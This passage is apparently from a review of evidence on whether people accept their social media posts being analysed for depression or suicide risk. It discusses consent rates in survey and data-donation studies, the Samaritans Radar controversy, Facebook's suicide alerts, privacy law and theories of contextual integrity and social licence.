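| Software analyses speech and text, not faces | Rises slightly | Comfort is three to four points higher (Roemmich and Andalibi) |
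| Researchers publish tweets without asking | Falls | Almost 80% expect a request first (Williams and colleagues) |
| A data scandal is in the news | Falls for some | 23% more hesitant about showing a therapist their social media (Rieger and colleagues) |

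## What do people do when the request or the system is real?

Most of the percentages so far come from surveys that asked about a hypothetical situation and collected no posts. Some researchers have asked people to hand over their posts, usually to link them to medical records or survey answers. Other organisations have analysed posts without asking and found out afterwards what people thought.

### A request in an emergency department

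From March to October 2014, a University of Pennsylvania team asked patients in a city emergency department for access to their Facebook and Twitter posts, to compare with their medical records. Padrez, Ungar and colleagues (2015) report in *Linking social media and medical record data* that 71% consented. That percentage counts only people who had already agreed to join the study, a group that left out about three-quarters of the patients approached.

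In *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions* (Smith, Crutchley and colleagues, 2017), research assistants approached adults who were not severely ill and asked whether they used Facebook. They invited those who did to take part in a study about social media, and only then explained that it meant sharing posts and medical records. Patients who agreed went through a written consent form, logged in to Facebook and added the team's app, which showed a second screen listing what it would collect.

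| Stage | People | Share of everyone approached | Share of Facebook or Twitter users | Share of those who joined the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 5,256 | 100% | | |
| Used Facebook or Twitter | 2,717 | 52% | 100% | |
| Joined the study | 1,432 | 27% | 53% | 100% |
| Agreed to share posts | 1,008 | 19% | 37% | 70% |
| Team obtained the data | 748 | 14% | 28% | 52% |

The same 1,008 people therefore make up 19%, 37% or 70%, depending on the denominator. The published 71% is a slight rounding error. The last row comes from Smith and colleagues, who could not access 250 of the accounts. That should leave 758, but their later figures fit 748.

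Later accounts have applied the 71% to the wrong group. Cimiano, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Patient listening on social media for patient-focused drug development*, say that 71% of patients with a social media profile consented, which would be about 1,930 people, nearly twice the real number. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that researchers had asked more than 5,000 patients and that 71% had allowed access, which would be about 3,700 people.

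The proportion of social media users who would share their posts is between 37% and 70%, and probably closer to 37%. The lower figure assumes that none of the 1,285 users who declined to join the study would have shared. It is probably too low, because they declined before anyone had explained the sharing, and some may have felt too ill to take part. The higher figure assumes that they would have shared as readily as those who joined. It is probably much too high, because people who dislike researchers looking at social media could already have said no by declining to join.

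Patients who shared were about three years younger on average than patients who refused, and 42% of them posted at least daily, compared with 29% of those who refused. The patients who refused mentioned privacy, and some feared for their jobs.

In Ford and colleagues' survey, most of those who answered the question said they posted less when they felt very low. Yet among the 695 Facebook users whose posts Smith and colleagues obtained, people with a history of depression had posted 38 times on average in the previous six months, compared with 22 times for the others, after allowing for age, sex and race. Patients whose answers to a two-question test on the day they took part suggested depression had also posted more. Both findings can be true, because Smith and colleagues' hospital study compared different people, not one person's good and bad months. Frequent posters were also more likely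 to share their posts with the researchers, so someone who had gone quiet was less likely to be in the data.

### Public tweets and a polite question

The hospital served one city, whereas Al Baghal, Sloan and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Twitter and survey data*, looked at three surveys designed to represent all British adults. Each survey asked Twitter users for their username and for permission to add their Twitter data to their survey answers.

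In 2015, interviewers for the British Social Attitudes survey asked Twitter users face to face for permission to link their Twitter data to their survey answers. According to Cardiff University's *Acceptability to participants of novel data linkages* (2022), 37% (291 people) agreed. Only about half of the people selected for the survey had taken part, and only 18% of those used Twitter, so the researchers got permission from roughly 3% of the people they had set out to interview. In two surveys in 2017, people who answered online agreed less often than people who spoke to an interviewer. Jessop's *Consent to link survey & Twitter data* (2023) puts the rate in web surveys at about 27%. In Belgium, 24% of Twitter users agreed to similar requests, as did 27% in the United States, and those who agreed did not differ significantly from those who refused on any health measure.

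Researchers in the 2017 surveys asked only for publicly available information, which anyone could have collected without permission. Participants in the 2015 focus groups had argued that posting publicly amounts to consent, but most Twitter users refused when a researcher asked. Their refusal doesn't prove that they would object to anonymous counting. The researchers wanted to link tweets to a known person's survey answers, which is more intrusive than adding those tweets to a national total, and respondents lost nothing by refusing.

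A small reward also raised consent. Jessop's team repeated the request in 2022 with 3,928 Twitter users in a commercial panel. Without a reward, 42% agreed, compared with 61% when offered £2, so £2 was enough to persuade about a third of those who would otherwise have refused. The higher rate without a reward may reflect the panel, since Jessop found its members more willing than people in panels recruited by random sampling.

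People who agree may not know much about what they have agreed to. In another of the 2022 experiments, 14 of the 340 people offered the answer "Not sure, I would like more information" chose it. In earlier interviews, no participant fully understood the request, although none changed their mind after discussing it in detail. Jessop describes people using mental shortcuts to weigh risk, benefit, trust and control. Explicit consent of this kind is better than treating a public post as permission, even though it isn't fully informed.

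### Agreeing and then sending the data

Platforms have restricted researchers' access to posts, so many researchers now rely on data donation, in which users download a copy of their own data and send it to the research team. European data protection law gives people the right to obtain this copy. Because donation takes effort, researchers can compare people's stated willingness to share data with whether they actually do so.

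Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, invited 1,092 German Facebook users to do an extra, unspecified task at the end of a web survey, and 913 continued. When told that the task was to donate their Facebook data, 725 of the 913 (79%) said they were willing, and 345 of them did so. Those 345 were 48% of the willing, 38% of those who heard the request and 32% of those invited to continue. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as about one-third of the willing, which contradicts its own results, and *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) repeats that figure.

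Even these rates probably overstate how many people would let their posts be analysed for mental health monitoring. The request covered people's login times and the topics Facebook had inferred would interest them, but not their posts. Every panel member had also already let researchers install tracking software on a computer or phone. Among people who explained their refusal, the most common reasons were privacy (24%) and fear of misuse (20%). Those who agreed but then failed to provide the data mostly blamed technical problems, although only 41 people gave a reason.

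Failure to donate is therefore a poor measure of unwillingness, as a Hungarian study illustrates. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) used a 2022 survey in which people rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to donate social media data to various imaginary projects. Nine months later, the researchers sent the same people a real request for their Facebook and Google data. Of the 769 eligible people, 62% accepted the consent form but only 21% donated.

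People dropped out at every step. About a fifth never opened the project's website, and 13% stopped at the consent form. Another 17% consented but never began to upload, and 24% began but did not finish. Those who gave up during the upload had been less keen to begin with, averaging 5.4 out of 10 on the earlier question compared with 7.2 for those who finished, so difficulty was only part of the reason they stopped.

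Stated willingness predicted behaviour, but weakly. Of the people who rated their willingness 10 out of 10, 35% donated data, compared with 8% of those who rated it 0. Education made no significant difference to stated willingness, but the estimated chance of donating was under 10% for the least educated and over 30% for graduates. A project could therefore recruit people with a balanced mix of education levels and still receive data mostly from graduates. An illness that drains energy and concentration might also make people less likely to donate, though neither study tested this.

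Other projects have done no better. *Can’t get enough data?* puts the usual ceiling at 25% when researchers ask for a data donation at the end of a survey. *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data*, which covers 37 articles, attributes the method's limited use to low willingness. Keusch and colleagues describe an earlier German request for data from phone health apps, to which 12% of iPhone owners and 14% of Samsung owners agreed, but only 3% and under 1%, respectively, sent any data.

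In *Donate or Create?* (2025), researchers asked some participants for real posts about events that had caused a particular emotion, others for their recent posts, and others to write new posts for the study. Considerably more people declined when the posts had to be real, often citing privacy. People asked for a real post about something joyful finished more often than those asked about other emotions, partly because posts about other emotions were harder to find. This difference did not appear among people writing new posts. Volunteers may therefore supply many happy posts but few of the sad ones that a depression model needs.

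### An experiment nobody had agreed to join

While the Pennsylvania team was recruiting patients, Facebook's use of its own data caused an international row. In June 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 users who did not know they were taking part. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of their negative posts from another. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. The users' wording shifted in the same direction as their feeds, by roughly one word in a thousand.

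The researchers relied on implied consent, treating acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many users and academics were furious. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, added a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The lead researcher apologised for how the paper described the work and for any anxiety it had caused.

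People often cite the Facebook episode as evidence that the public rejects emotion analysis, but much of the anger was about Facebook altering what users saw in order to change how they felt. Population-level monitoring doesn't alter what people see or try to change how they feel. It does resemble the Facebook episode in using word-counting software and in not asking people first.

### Samaritans Radar

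Four months later, Samaritans, a well-liked charity that runs a British helpline for people in distress, made a similar assumption about public tweets when it launched Radar on 29 October 2014. After a Twitter user signed up on a website, Radar scanned the tweets of everyone that person followed. It looked for phrases such as "tired of being alone", "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

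When Radar flagged a tweet, it emailed the subscriber a link to it, asked whether they were worried and offered advice on how to help. It did not notify the person who wrote the tweet. Samaritans (2014) described the app as a safety net that gave friends a second chance to see a tweet they might have missed, and Twitter's head of safety outreach welcomed it.

Digiday (2014) reported that within days about 3,000 people had signed up and Radar was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts. The app was scanning the tweets of more than 500 other people for each person who had agreed to use it.

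Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* reports that some people praised the idea behind Radar, but many in Britain's mental health community reacted strongly against it. They first objected that nobody had asked, or even told, the people whose tweets it scanned. Critics also pointed out that anyone could follow a public account, so a bully or stalker could sign up to receive an email whenever their target was most vulnerable.

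Others said the app would damage the support it was meant to strengthen. People with mental health problems used Twitter to talk to each other, often using the exact phrases Radar searched for. One person who signed the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, quoted by Irish Tech News, wrote, "I no longer feel safe talking about my feelings". The petition asked Twitter to block the app because Samaritans had not acted, and warned that people who felt less safe would use Twitter less and lose touch with friends.

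Radar was also usually wrong. Digiday cites a report that only 4% of the tweets Radar flagged were genuine. The other alerts, sent in the name of a suicide-prevention charity, told people that a friend might be struggling when there was no good sign of it.

Samaritans defended the Radar app for more than a week. It argued on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". It added a list of users whose tweets Radar would skip, which people could join by direct message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* explains. On 4 November it said it was not responsible under data protection law for the information passing through the app, and that if it were, an exemption for protecting people's "vital interests" would probably apply.

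In Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), the data protection specialist Jon Baines argued that Samaritans must have had a role in handling the data, because it could not otherwise have run an opt-out list. He said the exemption was for matters of life and death, such as a hospital needing the records of an unconscious patient, and did not cover a crude keyword search with many false alarms. Baines saw no obstacle to an app that scanned only the tweets of people who had asked for it.

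Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later, saying it should have consulted more widely. It closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data.

### What the regulator decided

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in a letter to Samaritans on 19 December 2014 that the charity's Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. Information Rights and Wrongs (2015) obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it.

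The regulator's reasons apply to individual-level detection in general. Radar singled out identifiable people, and some flagged tweets would have revealed information about mental health, which the law protects more strictly. Publishing a tweet did not remove that protection, because an organisation must still use public information fairly and in ways people would reasonably expect. A warning from Samaritans also carried more weight than the original tweet, especially if the author was in no distress. The regulator doubted that a system with a 4% success rate could be fair. In its letter, it advised organisations not to collect people's information if they are unsure whether those people would be comfortable with it and cannot ask them.

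The letter also explains why the charity misjudged the reaction. Samaritans spent a year developing Radar and tested it on a large number of people, but most or all of them had some connection to the project, and many wanted it to succeed.

### Counting protesters

The campaign was effective, but it doesn't show what share of Twitter users disliked Radar. Digiday counted 15,000 tweets about the app, most of them negative, and the petition had more than 1,200 signatures when Samaritans suspended Radar, according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app*. Both numbers are small compared with the 1.6 million monitored accounts, and people who are angry about an app are more likely to tweet about it than people who are content.

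Everyone else's silence is no better as evidence. Radar emailed subscribers about the people it flagged but did not notify those people, so most of the people it monitored had no particular reason to know about it. The regulator had received no complaint that anyone had suffered damage and distress, but people would not complain about emails they didn't know existed.

Samaritans cited the 3,000 sign-ups as part of a positive response. Those people had agreed to receive alerts about others, which is weak evidence of whether they would have wanted their own posts to trigger alerts.

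The protest is better evidence about a smaller group. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* says it began with people who had experience of mental illness, people who worked in mental health, and their friends and relatives, and that they then brought in lawyers and other experts. Some of the protesters were the people Radar was meant to help, and if those people stop posting, such a system fails even if most users don't mind it.

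### Facebook's suicide alerts and European law

Facebook introduced a more ambitious system in 2017 and kept it. Its software scans posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk, including comments from friends such as "Are you ok?", without waiting for anyone to report a post or video. Human reviewers then decide whether to show the user sources of help or, if the danger seems immediate, contact the emergency services. Users could not opt out. In late 2018 Facebook said it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year.

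Journalists and academics criticised Facebook's system, but no campaign forced the company to withdraw it. That is weak evidence of public support, since Pew's 2019 survey found that more Americans opposed a very similar practice than supported it. Unlike Radar, Facebook's software sent no alerts to followers, and users could avoid it only by leaving the platform.

Facebook left the European Union out because of the EU's data protection rules. In 2020, its subsidiary Instagram began using software in Europe to find posts about suicide and self-harm and make them less visible, but without the step in which reviewers could pass a case to the emergency services.

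The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law since 2018, generally forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. Cimiano and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies or their suppliers, advise relying on public statements even in research, and say this rules out inferring a disease from someone's writing style. The exception may cover a post that says "I have depression", but it does not cover a model's guess based on the use of "I" and the hour of posting. They also note that research exemptions can allow such inferences when there is a scientific reason for them, but a platform watching its own users would find that harder to claim.

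### Messages to people on Weibo

In a study published in 2017, Chinese researchers Tan, Liu and colleagues sent direct messages to 4,222 users of the microblogging site Weibo who appeared to be having suicidal thoughts, and asked what they thought of receiving help this way. The researchers had first interviewed 17 people with suicidal thoughts about what such a message should contain.

Of the 4,222 users, 725 completed the questionnaire, and 570 of those (79%) were not opposed to online suicide intervention. Respondents wanted a short message from an account they could trust, with telephone numbers for crisis services. This evidence is unusual because the respondents had just experienced a form of the practice they were judging.

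The 79% figure has the same weakness as the hospital's 71%. The 570 people were 79% of those who replied but 14% of those the researchers contacted. "Not opposed" also includes people who were indifferent. The 3,497 who did not reply may have resented the message, never seen it, taken it for a scam, or been too unwell to answer.

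## Why might someone support the practice but refuse it for their own posts?

In the 2018 British survey, 60.0% of respondents supported software that looks for depressed Facebook users, and 43.9% would consent to analysis of their own posts. At least a quarter of the supporters would not consent for themselves, and Ford and colleagues do not report why. There are several possible reasons, and one person may have more than one. An operator could remove some of these reasons by changing the service, but could do nothing about others.

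### Approving of a service without joining it

The two answers may be consistent. A person can want Facebook users to have the option of this software without wanting it for themselves, just as someone can be glad that their town has a free counselling service but never use it.

People who think this way support a voluntary service, so their support should fall if it became compulsory. Only 15% of Ford and colleagues' respondents were comfortable with analysis without their explicit consent. In 2019, Pew asked Americans about platforms monitoring users for signs of depression, in a question that did not mention asking users first, and 27% found it acceptable. The two surveys differed in country, sample and answer options, and nobody seems to have asked the same people about both a voluntary and a compulsory version.

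This account shows that someone can consistently support the practice and refuse it for their own posts, but it doesn't explain why so many people decline. It also fits poorly with population-level monitoring, which usually includes everyone's public posts. Someone who supports that monitoring but wants their own posts left out is asking for an exception.

### Benefits to others, costs to oneself

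A person may think that monitoring does more good than harm overall and still expect to lose by taking part. Participants give up some privacy to produce a better estimate of depression, which benefits everyone, including people who refuse. One person's posts also make almost no difference to the result. Adding one user to a random sample of 10,000 reduces the sampling error by about 0.005%. Economists call this a free-rider problem, in which each person has a reason to stay out even though everyone may be better off if all take part.

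In Ford and colleagues' survey, the average respondent did not agree that the benefit to society, or to individuals, outweighed the risk to "my privacy". In Jessop's experiment with Twitter users, 42% agreed to share their data for nothing and 61% agreed for £2. Nobody with an absolute objection would change their mind for £2, so some of the refusals must have come from weighing fairly small drawbacks and benefits.

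If this explanation is right, supporters who refused should be more worried about privacy than supporters who agreed. The survey data could show whether they were, because the same respondents rated their worry and answered the yes-or-no questions, but the paper gives only the average worry for the whole group.

### Help for other people

Individual-level detection mainly benefits the person the software flags. People may support it because they think someone else needs it.

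*Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (Roemmich and Andalibi, 2021) reports interviews with 13 American social media users. The participants' ages, genders and recruitment method match those in Andalibi and Buss's 2020 study, and Buss helped to collect the data, so they are almost certainly the same 13 people. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

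The interviewers asked participants to imagine that a platform had inferred their emotions, then asked how they would feel if it used the result to support their wellbeing or help them feel better. The researchers deliberately did not specify what form this help would take, so participants were not all reacting to the same kind of help.

Most of the 13 disliked the idea. They compared the software with the people who usually give such help and thought it lacked four human qualities:

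- **Care.** One participant, who had been suicidal, did not think it very effective when Google responded to searches about suicide with a hotline number.
- **Expertise.** Participants meant both a therapist's training and a friend's personal experience.
- **Morality.** They expected the company behind the software to put profit first.
- **Shared humanity.** One said that "an algorithm is a thing", and feared what it could do in the wrong hands.

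A minority of participants became more positive when they thought about other people. Some liked the idea of supporting academic research on mental health. Others thought the software could reach people who have no family or friends to step in. The benefit they mentioned most was preventing serious harm, such as suicide or a school shooting. These participants still wanted users to know about the practice and agree to it. Those who hoped it would reach isolated people were still uncomfortable about its use on themselves. One participant disliked the idea "at an individual level" but might be "okay with it", within limits, for people in crisis, such as queer young people.

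Most participants still expected harm to others. They thought people might believe whatever Facebook told them about their health and overreact, parents might use the software to watch their children, and someone might be investigated over a misinterpreted post. Roemmich and Andalibi also list re-traumatisation, in which a message could revive a vulnerable person's distress. The participant they quote on this point spoke only of people getting angry with a machine that told them they sounded angry.

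Some participants would have been more comfortable if the software were accurate, suited to the type of problem, and shown to help. One would welcome an advert for a clinical trial for a rare disease but found adverts about mental health "slimy". Ford and colleagues' larger sample did not show this difference. On the five-point scale, average comfort with analysis was 2.76 for targeting general health advice and 2.74 for targeting mental health advice.

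Roemmich and Andalibi speculate that companies' publicity has taught people to see such software as a public good. A simpler explanation is that the participants already had help. Eleven of the 13 had a college or graduate degree, and the researchers note that graduates tend to have stronger support networks. If this explanation is right, people with less support should be more willing to let software analyse their own posts. The British survey did not measure this directly, but it did record depression, which might be expected to make people see more use for the software. People who had been depressed were if anything less willing to consent than the others (41% against 52.5%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

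### Distrust of whoever holds the data

People asked about the idea in general can imagine a responsible operator, but when asked about their own posts they may think of the company that holds those posts. One of the 13 participants, who was wary of platforms, could imagine trusting a new app built on neuroscience and psychiatric research. In Roemmich and Andalibi's later survey about employers and health care providers, trust in the analyst affected comfort more than any purpose did.

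Gaps in American health privacy law give this distrust some basis. Roemmich and Andalibi point out that the law covers medical data but not what a company infers about someone's mental health from their online activity. Companies can sell these inferences to insurers and advertisers, often without the person's knowledge.

Distrust of the operator should lower both support for the practice and consent to the analysis of one's own posts, since a company that misuses one person's data will presumably misuse other people's too. Distrust can therefore explain the gap only if people think about the operator when asked about their own posts but not when asked about everyone's. In that case, naming the same company in both questions should narrow the gap, mostly by reducing support. Naming a trusted operator should narrow it by increasing consent.

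### Posts that would mislead the software

People may also believe that the software works in general but would be wrong about them. Only 23% of Ford and colleagues' respondents thought that a recent low mood would show in their public activity. The team asked people to suppose that the technique worked well, but a program that is right about 80% of users still misjudges one in five. Anyone who jokes darkly or writes about other people's troubles has reason to expect to be misjudged.

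This belief doesn't always lead to refusal. Someone who posts only cat pictures may readily agree because there is nothing to find. The belief probably matters most to people who expect a false positive, and they would probably be more willing if they could see and correct the result before anyone acted on it.

A single survey of people who support the practice but refuse it for their own posts could test most of these explanations. It would vary the operator, the payment and the right to see the result, one at a time, and record which changes led people to consent.

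### Information that suits its setting

The explanations so far treat refusal as a personal preference, but refusers may be reacting to something wrong with the practice itself. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) presents a theory of what that might be. In this theory, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name.

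*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information with five parameters. The table applies them to the service in the British survey, which would choose who sees a charity's adverts.

| Parameter | A user tells friends about a bad week | Software analyses the post |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The platform |
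| Recipient | Friends | Whoever runs or buys the analysis |
| Type of information | What the user chose to say | An estimate of whether the user is depressed |
| Transmission principle (the condition for passing it on) | Friends will be discreet | The site's terms, or consent if someone asks for it |

Four of the five parameters change. The type of information matters most here, because the user never wrote the mental health estimate. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that if they may hold the posts, they may also hold whatever they can work out from them. People may accept that Facebook has their posts and friend lists and still be appalled that it has worked out their sexual orientation. Similarly, a company may be able to predict heart disease from someone's weight and habits, but people's expectation of confidentiality for a diagnosis still applies to the prediction.

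In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) argues that what users should expect depends on the area of social life, such as friendship, health care or education, rather than on the platform or its business model. Otherwise, the company would decide what its users should expect, and could defend analysing their posts on the grounds that analysis is normal on social media.

A new use of information may break a norm and still be better than the old use, so Nissenbaum would next ask whose interests it affects, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. In health care, these purposes can outweigh a patient's wishes, for example when public health officials need reports of an infectious disease. A defender of population-level monitoring could make the same argument. A critic could reply with Nissenbaum's example of patients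 who lie to their doctors or stay away because they fear where the information will go. If people with depression stopped posting for the same reason, they would lose their friends' support and the monitoring would become less accurate.

The theory explains well why people consent more easily to a psychiatrist than to a platform. It explains less well why they would treat their own posts differently from everyone else's, because the norms are the same whoever wrote the post. But it suggests that the two survey questions make people think of different information flows. Nissenbaum cites two large experiments showing that people interpret a description in different ways if it leaves out any of the parameters, and a question about "the idea in general" leaves out several.

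Critics object that contextual integrity does not produce definite answers. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), cites several of them and adds that, if courts adopted the theory, companies with better lawyers would exploit the uncertainty. For example, an analyst who sees depression monitoring as health care may approve of it, while one who sees it as an intrusion on friendship will not.

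### A licence that a small minority can withdraw

Social licence is public acceptance of an activity as a whole, rather than of any one flow of information. The idea comes partly from industries such as Australian mining, where a company can obey the law and still face protests and delays if people don't trust it. The standard example in health data is care.data, an English scheme to collect records from family doctors every month for research and planning unless patients opted out.

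In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the public strongly approved of research using medical records and that regulators were too cautious. According to *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015), the designers of a National Health Service data-sharing scheme similarly assumed that most patients would be happy to share their data. Within weeks of the start of a public information campaign, concern was so strong that the health service suspended the scheme for six months in February 2014. Vezyridis, in *Against false dichotomies in the politics and ethics of big data exploitations*, reports 1.9 million opt-outs and says the government scrapped the scheme three years after its announcement.

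Carter and colleagues give three reasons why the care.data scheme failed. First, it did not give people good grounds for trust. Its leaflet, which was addressed to households and could pass for junk mail, explained the benefits but not the risks and contained no opt-out form. Second, the scheme broke the expectation that what patients tell their doctor stays private. Third, people could not be sure that it served the public, because one of its aims was economic growth and it was unclear which companies would get the data. *Care.data and access to UK health records* also criticises the scheme's protection of anonymity.

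Carter and colleagues point out that people care about different things as patients than as citizens. This fits the survey result well, since a person can approve as a citizen and refuse as a user. The distinction does not explain the refusal, but it implies that an operator should not treat 60% support as permission to proceed. The 1.9 million opt-outs amounted to less than 4% of England's population, and protests by a small group also ended Samaritans Radar.

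Carter and colleagues would expect an operator to communicate in both directions, avoid exploiting people and serve the public good. The operator would have to keep doing so, because maintaining a licence is "an ongoing process, not a one-off exercise" (University of Edinburgh, 2021).

### Is it fair to leave the cost to others?

Someone who wants the benefits of monitoring but withholds their own posts seems to be asking other people to give up their privacy. If most supporters did the same, the loss of privacy would fall on the people who did not object, many of whom might not know about the monitoring.

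The usual reply is that an opt-in system, which includes only people who agree to take part, imposes nothing on anyone. Most people approve of blood donation but few give blood, and nobody accuses the rest of exploiting the donors. The objection is stronger against an opt-out system, which includes everyone who does not refuse, and strongest when people cannot refuse at all. Roemmich and Andalibi quote a Facebook representative who told a journalist that people were "opting into" suicide-risk scanning by using the site.

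Opt-in systems can affect people who did not join. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target learned what pregnant women tend to buy from customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, then used this to identify other customers who were probably pregnant. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose about themselves can be used to infer the same thing about everyone else. The 2013 depression index worked in the same way, using data from 476 volunteers to train a model that then scored 132 million tweets.

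Asking for consent answers the objection only if the operator asks both the people whose data train the model and the people it scores. Scoring strangers' posts imposes on them even if everyone in the training data agreed. Publishing only totals and discarding the individual scores makes the imposition smaller, but nobody has asked the strangers whether they accept it.

### What opting in does to the estimate

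One drawback of asking everyone first is that the people who agree may differ from those who don't. The best evidence comes from research on medical records. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers actually asked for consent. In the opt-in studies, 84% of people agreed on average, and in the only study that used opt-out alone, 96.8% stayed in. In one study that used both methods, 21% opted in and 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. This is the fairest comparison, because the other studies asked different people for different things, though opt-out figures also include everyone who never read the letter about the study.

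People who opted in were more likely to be male, well educated and well off. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. But the results will still be biased if people with depression are less willing to join than others of the same sex, education and income.

Suppose that 170 of 1,000 users have a common mental disorder, and that 41% of them agree to take part, compared with 52.5% of the other 830. These are the consent rates in the British survey for people with and without past depression, used here only as an illustration. About 70 people with a disorder and 436 without one would join. Even if the software made no mistakes, it would find a disorder in 70 of 506 people, or 13.8% instead of 17%. In general,

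share among volunteers = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the true rate, a is the consent rate among people with a disorder and b is the rate among everyone else. The number of users does not matter, so a million volunteers would give the same wrong answer as a thousand.

The trend would still be visible if the error were constant, but consent rates can change. If a data scandal reduced them to 30% and 45%, the estimated rate of depression would fall to 12.0% even if the true rate had not changed. The error could also go the other way. People who have been depressed may volunteer more readily because the subject matters to them, as they probably did for the British survey itself.

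Researchers can measure the error by giving a depression questionnaire to a representative sample before asking for access to their posts. The answers of those who agree and those who refuse give a and b directly, at least for people willing to answer a questionnaire. One team asked survey respondents for access to their Twitter accounts and found no significant difference in health between the two groups. But only about a quarter agreed, and a comparison with so few people could miss a difference large enough to distort the estimate.

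## Why do the studies give different answers, and how far can they be trusted?

Depending on the study, 15%, 27%, 60% or 74% of people accept posts being analysed for signs of mental illness. The table below groups the main results by whose posts people were asked about.

The largest study of teenagers, *Tracing Tomorrow* (Pavarini, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2024), analysed the choices of 7,337 people aged 16 to 18 in the UK who played an online game in early 2020. In the game, a letter from the player's doctor warns of a risk of depression, and the player decides whom to tell and what help to accept. Finally, an educational institution offers to track the player's mental health through digital data, which in this study mainly meant social media activity and internet searches. The researchers told players to make the choices as themselves.

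Quotation marks in the table show exact wording, and the numbers are people who answered that question.

| Study and respondents | When | Number | Question | Whose posts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikal and colleagues: US Twitter users | 2015 | 26 | Discussion of tracking depression through public tweets | People's | Most accepted it if anonymous and aggregated |
| Ford and colleagues: UK social media users | 2018 | 160 | "I support the idea of the use of this software" | People's | 60% yes |
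| Pew: US adults | 2019 | 2,132 | Is it acceptable for a platform to monitor posts for depression, to connect people at risk to counselling? | People's | 27% yes, 45% no, 27% not sure |
| Goetzen and colleagues: US adults | 2020 | 1,138 | The same as Pew's | People's | A little over 40% yes, adjusted to match Pew's sample |
| Ford and colleagues | 2018 | 157 | "I would give consent for my Facebook content to be analysed for depression" | Own | 44% yes |
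| Ford and colleagues | 2018 | 157 | "comfortable with my Facebook content being analysed for depression without my explicit consent" | Own | 15% yes |
| McStay: British adults | 2015 | 2,068 | "I am not OK with my data being collected in this way" (emotion recognition by companies) | Own | 51% chose this, 39% accepted some form (average of five technologies) |
| Rieger and colleagues: US psychiatric patients in therapy | Published 2019 | 133 | Would you share posts with your therapist, if the therapist was concerned about you? | Own | 74% yes |
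| Pavarini and colleagues: UK 16–18s | 2020 | About 5,000 | Accept or reject the tracking service | Own | About half accepted |
| Padrez and colleagues: US emergency patients | 2014 | 1,432 | A real request for posts, to compare with medical records | Own | 70% agreed (37% of all social media users approached) |

### How much comes from the question?

The biggest differences in the table are between answers to different questions, even when the same people answered them. Ford and colleagues' results range from 15% to 60% within one group of respondents. Only Pew and Goetzen's team used the same wording, and their results differ by about 15 points, although they surveyed different people a year apart. This is only one pair of surveys, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between studies comes from asking different questions.

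Whether a question was about people's own posts explains only part of the variation. Results for people's own posts range from 15% to 74%, depending on who would see the posts and whether anyone would ask first. The gap between 60% and 44% in Ford and colleagues' study has two possible causes, because one question asked whether people supported the idea for Facebook users in general, and the other asked whether they would consent to analysis of "my Facebook content". Some people who declined might have found the analysis of their posts acceptable but been reluctant to sign up for it.

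The last row of the table records what people did rather than what they said they would do. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*, a 2024 review, nevertheless lists it as a "survey-based study" and reports the 71% without mentioning the larger number of people who had already declined to join. Readers could easily mistake the figure for an opinion poll result.

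Even where different questions explain the different answers, the individual results may be unreliable, because several features of the studies could have pushed answers up or down. Hardly any of the researchers tested the effects of their own methods, so the directions of bias suggested below are mostly inferences.

### Who answered

Recruiting through mental health charities may have lowered the level of willingness Ford and colleagues found, because respondents who had experienced depression were, if anything, less willing than the others.

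The 2015 focus groups probably sounded more accepting than Twitter users as a whole, because recruiting through Reddit produced a young and mostly male group. Younger people were more accepting in most of the surveys. Men may be more accepting too, since Rieger and colleagues found that male patients would share an average of 8.6 of 14 kinds of phone data with researchers, compared with 6.3 for women, but willingness to share posts may not follow the same pattern.

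The surveys by Ford, Rieger and Pavarini and their colleagues all have the reverse imbalance, with women making up about 70% of respondents. This probably matters little, since weighting men and women equally in Rieger's results would raise the average from about 7.0 kinds of data to 7.5.

The people who never answered are a bigger problem. Anyone who joins a study about data sharing is probably readier than most to share data. The resulting error is

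error = share who did not respond × (willingness of respondents − willingness of non-respondents)

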